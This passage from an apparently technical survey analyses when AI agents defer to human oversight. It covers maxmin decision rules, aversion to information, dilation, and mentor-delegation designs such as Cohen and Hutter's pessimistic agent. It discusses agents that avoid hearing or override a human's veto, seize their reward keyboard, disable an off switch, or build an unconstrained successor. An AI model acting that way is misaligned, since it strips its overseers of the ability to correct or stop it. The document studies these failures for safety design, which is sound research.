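In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth shows that an agent that is not certain it will update correctly can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose our agent thinks that, with probability d, it will process her answer backwards, acting after a no and stopping after a yes. With t at 0.9, listening is worth 1.3 − 1.6d, which is less than 1 if d is above about 19 per cent. With t at 0.76, a d of 2 per cent is enough to make listening the worse choice. Neth gives two reasons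 to expect such doubts in AI systems. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced agent would probably realise that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong.

### Updating every prior

The usual way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately. If C is the set before the answer, the set after answer a is

C_a = {P(· | a) : P in C and P(a) > 0}.

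Economists call this prior-by-prior updating. Bradley and Steele consider it the most natural extension of Bayes' rule to sets.

Now suppose the agent knows nothing about the human's reliability, so that t could be anywhere from 0 to 1. It still knows that she is as likely as not to welcome the action, so acting now is still worth 1 under every prior. The probability that she would welcome the action is t after a yes and 1 − t after a no, and each could be anything from 0 to 1. Acting therefore has a worst case of −1 after either answer, and the agent would stop.

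If the agent foresees this, it values asking at 0. Acting now is worth 1, so it acts without asking and would give up any amount below 1 to avoid hearing her answer.

The agent would not refuse under any single prior in the set. If it knew t, it would value listening at 1 or more, as Good's theorem requires. Even if t were 0, her answer would be useful, because the agent could do the opposite of what she said and expect 1.5. The agent refuses because the worst prior changes with the answer. After a yes, the worst case is that she always gives the wrong answer, and after a no, it is that she always gives the right one. Before she answers, the agent evaluates acting under one value of t at a time, and for each value a good result after one answer offsets a bad result after the other.

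Some knowledge of her reliability removes the problem. Let L be the lowest value of t in the set, and let the highest still be 1. After a yes, the worst case for acting is 4L − 1, so the agent acts if L is above 0.25. After a no it stops, because it still has to allow for an answer that is certainly right. It therefore follows her answer, and it values asking at

½ × (4L − 1) = 2L − 0.5.

Asking is worth 1 when L is 0.75. When L is 0.5, asking is worth only 0.5, so the agent acts without permission. Once the agent knows that t is at least 0.75, it has no reason to avoid her answer, and if L is above 0.75, it strictly prefers to ask.

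### Dilation

In the example with no information about t, both possible answers replace a precise probability of one half with the whole range from 0 to 1. This is an example of dilation, in which the range of probabilities for an event becomes wider and still contains the old range, whichever answer arrives. Seidenfeld and Wasserman published basic results on dilation in 1993. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with the familiar result that free information is worth having before a final decision. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld gave examples in 2008 in which an agent in effect accepts a loss to avoid dilation.

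Bradley and Steele illustrate dilation with two urns. Urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided. A fair coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and −1 if it is white. Before the agent learns which urn was selected, the probability of black is exactly one half, because any black marble missing from one urn is in the other. After it learns the urn, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. A maxmin agent accepts the bet if it doesn't know the urn and refuses it if it does, so it will pay not to find out. In our example, hearing a yes corresponds to learning that the coin selected X, and t corresponds to the share of black marbles in X.

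Dilation can occur only if the set of priors allows for the answer being unrelated to the truth. In our example, the answer is unrelated to her wishes when t is one half. If L is above one half, a yes always raises the probability that she would welcome the action and a no always lowers it, so there is no dilation. The agent can still be averse to information, which a designer who checked only for dilation would miss. When L is 0.6, for example, asking is worth 0.7 and acting is worth 1.

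Repeated questions can help if L is above one half and her errors are independent. With L at 0.6, the majority of nine answers is right at least 73.3 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven at least 75.3 per cent, so the agent would listen to eleven answers but not nine. If the range of t includes one half, no number of answers is enough, because the agent must allow for the possibility that they are all noise. Real errors also tend to repeat, since someone who misunderstands a question once will probably misunderstand it again. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation also appears in certain robust Bayesian models as the amount of data grows without limit.

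Whether this makes the maxmin rule irrational is disputed. In 2009, Al-Najjar and Weinstein used aversion to information to argue against the view that ambiguity aversion is rational, and other economists published replies. Bradley and Steele accept that a rational agent can have a set of probabilities, but think it irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, since a sensible person could ignore evidence that didn't help. They therefore blame the rules that require such payments. They prefer a permissive rule of the same kind as maximality, which allows both acting and stopping after either answer in our example.

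They prove that their rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits this, and they note that earlier work shows no rule can do better. This is a reasonable defence of sets of probabilities, but it is less useful to someone who wants an agent to ask, because the rule also permits the agent not to ask.

### Listening is not the same as handing over the choice

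Neth uses aversion to information to argue that deference is not guaranteed. The case for deference in the off-switch game resembles Good's theorem, because the agent defers in order to learn what the human wants. An agent that has a set of priors and is averse to ambiguity may have no incentive to learn this. A referee suggested that designers could avoid building such agents. Neth calls this reasonable but replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want AI agents to share these attitudes.

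He also distinguishes listening to the human from handing over the choice, which the comparison with Good's theorem treats as the same. An agent that only listens can hear a veto and still go ahead, whereas an agent that hands over the choice has to accept the human's decision. Good's theorem covers listening but not handing over the choice, which removes an option from the agent.

If our agent knows t, handing over the choice is worth 2t − 0.5, which is below 1 whenever t is below 0.75, while listening is always worth at least 1. So an agent that satisfies all of Good's assumptions can be willing to listen but unwilling to accept a veto, as in Neth's hotel example, which has misleading signals. If t could be anywhere from 0 to 1, handing over is worth −0.5 to the maxmin agent, listening is worth 0 and acting is worth 1. The agent avoids handing over because her answer may be wrong, and avoids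 listening because it foresees that it would stop no matter what she said.

Neth presents aversion to information and misleading answers as separate reasons why an agent might not defer. For a maxmin agent in the one-decision game, however, aversion to information depends on the possibility of misleading answers. If the human always tells the truth, each answer leads the agent to the right choice, so listening dominates acting, just as asking did in the off-switch game with a human who never errs. By contrast, an agent that doubts whether it will update correctly may refuse even a truthful answer.

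### Adding priors until the plans agree

The maxmin agent in the example predictably changes its mind: it prefers acting to stopping before she answers, but prefers stopping after either answer. This violates dynamic consistency, the condition that if one plan is at least as good as another after every possible answer, it should also be at least as good beforehand.

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) identify the sets of priors that avoid such reversals as the rectangular ones. We can split any prior into the probabilities of the possible answers and the probabilities of the states after each answer. A set is rectangular if recombining these parts from different priors in the set always gives a prior that is also in the set. For instance, we can take the probabilities of yes and no from one prior, the probabilities of the states after a yes from another, and those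 after a no from a third.

Their main theorem concerns an agent whose preferences satisfy the maxmin axioms at every stage. When all payoffs come at the end, such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its sets of priors are rectangular and it updates them prior by prior. The value of acting now is then the worst-case average of the values that acting would have after each answer, so Good's argument works again and listening first is never worse.

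The set in our example isn't rectangular. The probability that she would welcome the action is t after a yes and 1 − t after a no, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. The smallest rectangular set that contains it lets the two vary separately, and one of the new priors sets both to 0. Under this prior the action is certainly unwelcome, so acting now is worth −1 and the agent stops. Asking is worth 0, the same as stopping, because the agent would stop after either answer. The agent is now consistent, but it no longer uses its knowledge that she is as likely as not to welcome the action.

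The enlarged set gives a better result when her answers have some minimum reliability. If the lowest t is L, the lowest probability that she would welcome the action is L/2, so acting now is worth 2L − 1. Asking is worth the same as before.

| Lowest t | Original set: act, ask | Choice | Rectangular set: act, ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | Act | −1, 0 | Stop |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | Act | 0, 0.5 | Ask |
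| 0.75 | 1, 1 | Act or ask | 0.5, 1 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.3 | Ask | 0.8, 1.3 | Ask |

When L is between 0.25 and 0.75, the extra priors turn an agent that acts without permission into one that asks and follows the answer. Someone who wants deference might therefore prefer the larger set, but whether it is justified depends on what the agent knows. Letting the two probabilities vary separately is natural if the agent has separate records of how often the human's approvals and vetoes turn out to be right. It is much less natural if the agent has good evidence that she welcomes half of all such actions, because the larger set discards that evidence.

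Epstein and Schneider describe a similar difficulty with Ellsberg's urn. The agent that considers urns with 15 to 45 black balls values a bet on black-or-yellow at 66.7 and one on red-or-yellow at 50. Suppose it will learn whether the ball is yellow before it learns the exact colour. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, red-or-yellow is worth 40 and black-or-yellow 33.3, so the agent's preference reverses. The smallest rectangular set restores consistency, but it makes red-or-yellow worth 50 and black-or-yellow 44.4 from the start, so the agent no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. Epstein and Schneider conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

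They have fewer doubts about settings where the agent's beliefs naturally concern the next step, such as a random walk in which the probability of an upward step lies in a known range. They also distinguish the probability laws the agent thinks possible from the priors that represent its preferences, since those priors can include the effects of planning ahead. On this reading, the agent doesn't have to believe that the action is certainly unwelcome, but it still behaves as though this were possible and stops.

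Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. A set that is rectangular when an agent first learns whether the ball is yellow may not be rectangular when it first learns whether the ball is red. So if an agent can choose which question to ask the human first, its designer needs to know the order of the questions to construct a single enlarged set.

### Committing to a plan

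The agent can also keep its original set, choose a complete plan before it hears the answer, and stick to that plan. With t anywhere from 0 to 1, the four plans have these values:

| Plan | Value for a given t | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Act whatever she says | 1 | 1 |
| Act after a yes, stop after a no | 2t − 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stop after a yes, act after a no | 1.5 − 2t | −0.5 |
| Stop whatever she says | 0 | 0 |

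The agent commits to acting regardless of what she says. Listening no longer does any harm, since it is worth the same as acting at once, but it doesn't do her any good either, because the agent goes ahead even if she says no. Following her answer becomes the best plan only when L is above 0.75, the same threshold as before.

In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern show that an agent can avoid dilation by ignoring information, and they defend doing so in some situations of this kind, even when the information is relevant to the prediction the agent has to make. Their argument is sound when the agent is predicting an outcome using a source of unknown quality. But when the source is the person the agent works for and her answer is a veto, ignoring it defeats the purpose of asking.

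Sticking to the plan also requires the agent to consider outcomes that didn't happen. After a no, acting looks bad if the agent considers only what can still happen, because t might be 1, but it looks acceptable if the agent remembers that a t of 1 would have brought a gain of 3 after a yes. Economists use "consequentialism" to mean the assumption that an agent ignores such possibilities, not the ethical theory of the same name.

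In *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, Knox (2003) drops this assumption. He develops a theory for investors who dislike ambiguity and learn from past returns, and uses examples to argue that consequentialism can become unattractive when an agent has several priors. His conditions allow more sets of priors than just the rectangular ones, so investors don't always have to add priors to make their preferences consistent.

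### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel apply maxmin choice to learning agents in a theory called infra-Bayesianism. They start from a problem with ordinary Bayesian learning. Its standard guarantees assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly, but an agent much smaller than the world can't have such a hypothesis. For example, its model of a human will leave out most of what goes on in her head.

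An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some regularities and leave the rest open. In the simplest version, it is a crisp causal law, which assigns each policy a credal set of probability distributions over everything the agent might do and observe. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. For example, the law might be that a human's answers are right at least 90 per cent of the time, with no claim about how she arrives at them. That law can be true even if every detailed model of her that the agent could build is false.

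The agent evaluates each policy by its highest expected loss over the credal set and prefers the policy with the lowest such loss. If we treat loss as negative utility, this is the maxmin rule. The agent can also have an ordinary prior over several laws and average their worst-case losses using the prior's weights. These weights allow weaker guarantees for complicated laws, which are harder to learn.

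Infra-Bayesian updating keeps the agent's later choices in line with its original plan by recording what the plan would have achieved after other observations. Each element of the set becomes a pair (m, b). The measure m contains the probabilities of the states that are compatible with the observation, without rescaling them to add up to 1. The constant b is the expected utility that the plan would have had if the observation had been different. The agent then values an option f at

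V(f) = min over (m, b) of m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the sum of f's utilities weighted by m. Rescaling all these values afterwards doesn't change the ranking.

In our example, suppose the agent plans to act after a yes and has just heard a no. For a given t, the unrealised yes contributes ½ × (4t − 1), and acting now contributes ½ × (3 − 4t). These add up to 1 for every t, so acting is worth 1. Stopping leaves only the first term, which can be as low as −0.5, so the agent acts as planned. If the agent knows that t is at least 0.9, acting after a no is still worth 1 but stopping is worth 1.3, so the agent accepts the veto. The update produces the same choices as committing to the best plan in advance, so it also lets the agent override a human whose reliability is unknown.

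In the theory's learning results, a policy's regret under a law is its worst-case expected loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy could achieve under that law. A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies has regret that approaches zero under every law in the class as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. If a countable class is learnable and the agent's prior gives every law in it a positive weight, then any family of policies optimal under that prior learns the class. An optimal policy always exists under the theory's assumptions.

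These results are useful because they don't require the agent to have the true environment among its hypotheses. But regret measures the agent only against the best guarantee each law allows. Under a law that places no constraint on the human's reliability, the best guarantee in our example is 1 per decision. An agent that ignores every veto achieves this, so learning the law perfectly would not make the agent more deferential.

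The results are also easier to apply when the agent finds out how well it has done, since the theory defines loss in terms of what the agent does and observes. Suppose the agent faces our example repeatedly and considers two laws. Under the first, her answers are right at least 90 per cent of the time, so following them guarantees the agent 1.3 per decision. The second leaves her reliability unspecified. If the agent later sees whether each action was welcome, it can learn whether following her answers is worthwhile. If it never sees this, it cannot learn how reliable she is from her answers, because yes and no are equally common at every value of t. The agent can then secure the guarantee of 1 under the second law only by always acting, but this gives it 1 instead of 1.3 when the first law is true, so no policy has low regret under both laws.

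Learnability also fails if trying something once can cause permanent harm. An agent that can't tell whether an action is valuable or disastrous has to try it to find out, and by then it may be too late to use what it has learned. If the agent can hand such decisions to a mentor, it can learn from what the mentor does without trying the action itself.

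## Agents that hand decisions to a mentor while they learn

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of why an agent can't always learn safely by itself. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 every round, and taking action b even once reduces every later reward to 0. In another environment, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. A state that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve is called a trap.

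Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. These assumptions fit video games better than surgery. Another solution is to give the agent a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can make decisions in its place. The human in the off-switch game has to judge the agent's proposal, but a mentor chooses the action while the agent watches. The mentor doesn't need to recognise every dangerous plan, as long as the mentor's own actions are safe.

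### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with worst-case choice. After each action, their agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. It has a list of world-models, each giving the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history. It also has a list of mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following. It starts with a prior over each list and updates both by Bayes' rule.

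At every step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by their posterior probability.
2. It keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a fixed fraction β.
3. It works out the expected reward of every policy under each model it has kept, and plans to follow the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. That lowest expected reward is the pessimistic value.
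4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posteriors, and works out how much reward the mentor would collect if both were correct.
5. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive number, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

The first three steps are the maxmin rule, applied to a set of models that the agent derives from a single posterior. The designer chooses β, and the evidence then determines which models are in the set.

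As an illustration, suppose the agent has three world-models and is choosing between a familiar plan and a new one.

| World-model | Posterior probability | Familiar plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |

If β is 0.9, the agent keeps models 1 and 2. The new plan has a worst case of 0.8, so the agent prefers it. If β is 0.96, the agent keeps all three models and prefers the familiar plan, which has a pessimistic value of 0.5.

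Now suppose β is 0.96 and the agent is certain that the mentor would follow the new plan. If the agent draws model 1, it estimates the mentor's value at 0.9, which is 0.4 above the pessimistic value. Cohen and Hutter suggest using a random number spread evenly between 0 and 2, which has a 20 per cent chance of being below 0.4. The probability is 15 per cent for model 2 and zero for model 3. Overall, the agent hands over about 18 per cent of the time.

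### Why the agent hands over

In this example the agent refuses to follow the new plan but sometimes lets the mentor follow it, because it scores its own plans by their worst case and the mentor by a random draw from the agent's beliefs.

If the agent scored the mentor by the worst case as well, the new plan would be worth 0 in her hands too, and it would never hand over. The same is true in general when the mentor follows a deterministic policy. The pessimistic value is already the highest worst case that any deterministic policy can achieve, so hers can't exceed it. (A mentor who randomises could have a higher worst case, just as a coin toss between tea and coffee has a higher worst case than either drink. But that is only because the agent leaves randomised policies out of its own plans.)

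Cohen and Hutter add deference to the maxmin rule as a separate rule. The agent doesn't rank handing a decision to the mentor among its options, and it evaluates its plans as though it would carry them out without the mentor. They add this rule because a pessimistic agent avoids exploring, so it might never find out that a new plan is good. They took the idea from Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent explores by acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis.

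Pessimism affects deferral more directly when the pessimistic value is 0, meaning that every plan would bring no reward under at least one model the agent takes seriously. The maxmin rule by itself would rank all the plans equally, so the agent could pick any of them. The agent calls the mentor only because its designers chose to break the tie that way.

### What the agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results. All three assume that the list of world-models includes the true environment and that the list of mentor-models includes the mentor's true policy.

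The agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's would from the same position. As evidence accumulates, each world-model either comes to predict accurately what the agent will observe or loses all its posterior probability. The worst case over the remaining models therefore becomes accurate for anything the agent does often enough. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better by some fixed margin. The agent would keep handing decisions to her, so it would learn what her policy achieves over the next k steps and could then copy her for those steps. Any remaining advantage would come from rewards more than k steps away. Since later rewards count for less, a large enough k would make that advantage smaller than the margin, which contradicts the assumption.

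The probability of handing over also tends to zero. A pair of models that keeps some posterior probability can't keep predicting a higher value than the agent achieves by itself, so the random estimate of the mentor's value eventually stops exceeding the pessimistic value by any noticeable amount. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true rewards are always above some positive number, which ensures that the pessimistic value is 0 only finitely many times.

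The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true environment. The number c is the prior probability of a modified environment, divided by w. The modified environment matches the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are 0. If the prior favours simple models, c is smaller for events that take longer to describe.

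The proof relies on the copy, which makes the same predictions as the true environment until E happens. Evidence before then can't distinguish the two, so the copy's posterior probability stays at c times that of the true environment. The models that the agent leaves out have a total probability below 1 − β, so the copy must be in the set as long as its probability is above 1 − β. Any plan that would cause E immediately then has a worst case of 0, so the agent either finds a better plan or hands the decision to the mentor.

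The remaining risk is that misleading evidence makes the truth look so improbable that the copy drops out of the set. The reciprocal of the truth's posterior probability stays constant on average, so the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. The copy can drop out only if the truth's posterior probability falls to (1 − β)/c, which happens with probability at most (1 − β)/(c × w).

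Suppose w is 0.01, c is 0.1, and the designers will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00005, so β must be at least 0.99995. At a β of 0.99, the formula gives a lower bound of −9 on the probability of success, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent gains confidence in the true model before it makes decisions. If this raised w to 0.5, a β of 0.9975 would be enough.

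The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. If they trust the mentor never to cause a certain kind of disaster, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it either. The designers can also treat "an action the mentor would never take" as an event, as long as the agent's models can recognise such actions.

The same mechanism might help when the agent is unsure what its reward stands for. Cohen and Hutter imagine one model in which the reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard in Oxford, and another in which it measures how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. If the pessimistic agent's set includes both models, the agent values seizing the keyboard no more highly than it would under the operator-satisfaction model alone, which is presumably very little. Of their arguments,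 this comes closest to addressing ambiguity about preferences, but they offer it only as informal motivation, and they recommend taking the danger of the agent seizing the keyboard more seriously than the argument that pessimism might prevent it.

### Where the guarantees stop

Computing the agent's posterior and plans is intractable unless the list of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter present the design as an ideal that practical systems might approximate. Their performance results are also purely asymptotic, so they don't establish how many decisions the agent must hand over before it matches the mentor.

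The safety theorem covers only the first time an event happens, so once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it. The theorem applies to any event E, so the agent avoids unprecedented successes as well as unprecedented disasters.

Even an extremely pessimistic agent doesn't become a copy of its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half for any value of β. An observer who watches for long enough will become 99 per cent certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that certain.

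The observer's certainty is an unprecedented event, so the safety theorem applies to it. Together, the two theorems imply that when β is close to 1, the agent probably brings the observer near the threshold and the mentor then crosses it by choosing heads. The mentor does nothing unusual, but she acts in a situation the agent created. A mentor who would never cause a disaster alone might therefore cause one after taking over from the agent.

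### When deference fades

Cohen and Hutter regard the decline in handovers as a success, because the agent needs less supervision over time. The decline is more worrying if people rely on the agent's uncertainty to keep it under control. In Neth's hotel example, the agent gains less from asking as it becomes more confident about the human's wishes, so eventually even a small drawback to asking is enough to stop it.

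Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made this into a general objection, which the LessWrong page *Fully updated deference* explains. Suppose designers make an agent unsure of its goal and tell it to accept shutdown because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. The agent may do even better by observing them to learn what they know. Once it has learned all it can this way, it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but humans could tell it without correcting its mistake about the paperclips.

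If an agent's models include the truth, as Cohen and Hutter assume, it can reasonably stop asking once it has learned what the human wants, because her veto would then only prevent things she would welcome. If the truth is missing, the models that remain can agree and still be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) notes that, given independent data, the posterior then settles on whichever theories are statistically closest to the truth. The agent would stop asking even though it was mistaken. A mentor who noticed the mistake would need some other way to intervene, because in Cohen and Hutter's design only the agent's rule decides when she acts.

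Making the agent more pessimistic by raising β makes it keep improbable models for longer, but for every β below 1 it still eventually stops asking. The agent may also stop relying on the human well before it has learned everything, if it can get the information elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an agent that disables its off switch, learns what it needs from other sources, and only then decides what to do.

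Some designs avoid the problem by not basing deference on uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is about when to use limited human oversight, and its agent doesn't try to learn the human's reward function. *The Veto Variable* also mentions a proposal by Thornley, in which an agent accepts shutdown because it has no preference between futures of different lengths. Such an agent could be certain of its goal and still let people switch it off.

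### When an agent can safely stop asking

An agent that can't predict what its mentor would do can't safely stop asking. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces T situations in turn and in each one either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding such harm in all T situations, but it never observes the probabilities. It can only rely on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of at most L times the distance between the two.

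They prove that this isn't enough. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows. To construct one, they divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Asking about one section tells the agent nothing about the others, so it has to guess wherever it hasn't asked.

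For example, suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 equal sections and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 90 per cent of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of these. A wrong action adds 0.0025 per cent to the risk on average, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of getting through every round is then about 1 in 77,000.

The outlook is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting where catastrophes are impossible. The class must have a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two measures of how varied its decisions can be. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also arrive with some randomness. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy drawn according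 to these weights, but it asks the mentor when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor answered with the proposed action. Both the extra risk of catastrophe and the proportion of rounds with a question approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

However, the proportion of rounds in which the agent asks for help can fall very slowly. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound allows about 100,000 questions in a million rounds when one number describes each situation, and about 720,000 when ten numbers are needed. Real situations usually need many more than ten, so the agent might ask for help most of the time for as long as anyone used it.

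In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) improve the bound and extend the result to agents that also collect rewards and whose actions affect what happens next. They prove that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier problem also earns nearly as much reward per round as the mentor. They compare the agent with a mentor who follows her own path from the same starting point, whereas Cohen and Hutter compare it with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. An agent that had already fallen into a trap would pass Cohen and Hutter's test, because the mentor could do no better from there.

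In both of these algorithms, the agent asks the mentor because the situation is unfamiliar, and it needs a good measure of similarity to recognize that. Neither algorithm has a prior or takes a minimum over world-models.

### Delegating until the hypotheses agree

Kosoy's algorithm uses hypotheses and applies a worst-case test only to safety. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor, her term for the mentor. The advisor never enters a trap and, in every state, has at least a small probability ε of taking the best action.

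The agent starts by assigning equal probability to each of a finite number of hypotheses. Every so often, it draws one at random and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers possible implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current situation. If so, the action might lead to a trap, and the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

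Delegating helps the agent settle the disagreement. Under the hypothesis the agent drew, the advisor takes the action with probability above ε. If she takes it, the agent can rule out every hypothesis under which she never would. If she repeatedly doesn't take it, the drawn hypothesis becomes less likely. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so a far-fetched hypothesis can't keep it delegating forever.

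Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss compared with the best possible policy approaches zero as it plans further ahead. This is stronger than matching the advisor, who may choose the best action only rarely. The number of delegations grows roughly with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long needs about ten times as many. The proof requires a finite number of states and a finite set of hypotheses that includes the true one. Doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples the bounds.

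### Refusing instead of asking

Bengio and colleagues use a worst-case test to decide when an AI system should refuse an action. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overrule that member when they correctly predict harm, so the test uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, which never underestimates the danger.

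Some theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues weight each theory's prediction by the theory's probability. For a proposed action, let p(τ) be the posterior probability of theory τ and h(τ) the probability of harm it predicts. Their method selects the theory with the largest product p(τ) × h(τ) and rejects the action if that theory's h(τ) is above some limit.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each theory's two probabilities gives 0.0009, 0.045 and 0.01. The rule selects the second theory, which has the largest product, and puts the risk at 50 per cent. Averaging over the theories would put it at about 5.6 per cent, and an unweighted worst case would put it at 100 per cent. If the limit were 10 per cent, the system would refuse an action that an averaging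 system would allow.

The rule gives a valid bound once the true theory has the highest posterior probability. The selected theory has at least as large a product of posterior probability and predicted harm as the true theory. Since its posterior probability is no larger, it must predict at least as much harm. With independent observations from a fixed source, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability if its prior probability isn't zero. The result doesn't establish how much data this takes. For other kinds of data, Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds that hold with some probability.

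The theories can include different interpretations of what people mean by harm, so the test can account for ambiguity about preferences. But the system refuses when it is in doubt, and the test doesn't make it ask anyone. Designers who want it to consult a human have to add that step, as Cohen and Hutter did for their agent.

### Replacing the worst case with a single prior

An agent can also be cautious in this way without using a set of models. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give their agent one prior over all computable environments and have it maximise expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes it could gain little and lose a lot by trying something new.

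The agent hands over to a mentor whenever the highest expected reward it can achieve falls to −1 or below. If L is 99, this happens once it assigns a 2 per cent probability to receiving −99 forever, because 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1. The agent also hands over at random to learn from its mentors. The probability of starting a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and later ones last longer.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches the best of its mentors nearly all the time, and they bound how quickly this happens, which the 2020 paper doesn't do. Their safety result is also stronger. If L is large enough for a given event, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor does, whereas the earlier theorem showed only that this was probable. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, so an event that takes 20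 more bits to recognise requires an L about a million times as large.

The share of time taken up by random handovers falls slowly. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 per cent. Under the theorem's schedule, each handover around the millionth step then lasts about 230 steps and the agent acts for about 100 steps between handovers, so a mentor is in control about 70 per cent of the time. By around the billionth step, this falls to about 26 per cent.

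This agent maximises expected utility, so its caution comes from its beliefs about possible losses and from the scale of its rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this with maxmin expected utility over several priors. As in the 2020 design, though, the agent hands decisions to the mentor only because a separate rule requires it to. It plans its own actions as though the mentor would never take over.

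The design still can't be computed exactly, and it rules out beneficial novelties along with harmful ones. It also depends on the mentors acting safely in situations they didn't create. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

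## When the other party acts on its own interests

In the off-switch game and its variants, the agent and the human receive the same payoff, so the human has no reason to lie. But an agent may have to ask someone whose interests differ from those it serves. For example, an agent that buys software for a company might ask the head of a department which licences are worth paying for, and she might want to spend more than the company does. Her preferences affect how she answers, but they aren't the agent's goal. If the agent can't assign a probability distribution to her preferences, worst-case reasoning may give it less reason to let her decide.

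### Aligned delegation

Economists study this as a delegation problem, in which a principal relies on a better informed agent whose interests only partly match the principal's. Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, considers a principal who knows which utility functions the agent might have but assigns them no probabilities. The principal commits to rules in advance and judges them by their expected payoff under the worst of those utility functions. This worst case covers only the agent's preferences, because the principal has an ordinary prior over the facts the agent knows.

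One of Frankel's examples is a school that asks a teacher to grade pupils. The teacher knows how good each pupil is, but she may be too generous, too strict or too fond of extreme grades. Suppose there are two pupils, and the quality θ of each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. Grades also run from 0 to 1, and a grade of a costs the school (a − θ)². The most pessimistic school would rank three possible rules like this:

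| Rule | Worst average loss per pupil |
|---|---|
| The teacher grades freely | 1/3 |
| Both pupils get 1/2 | 1/12 |
| The teacher ranks the pupils, who get 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/18 |

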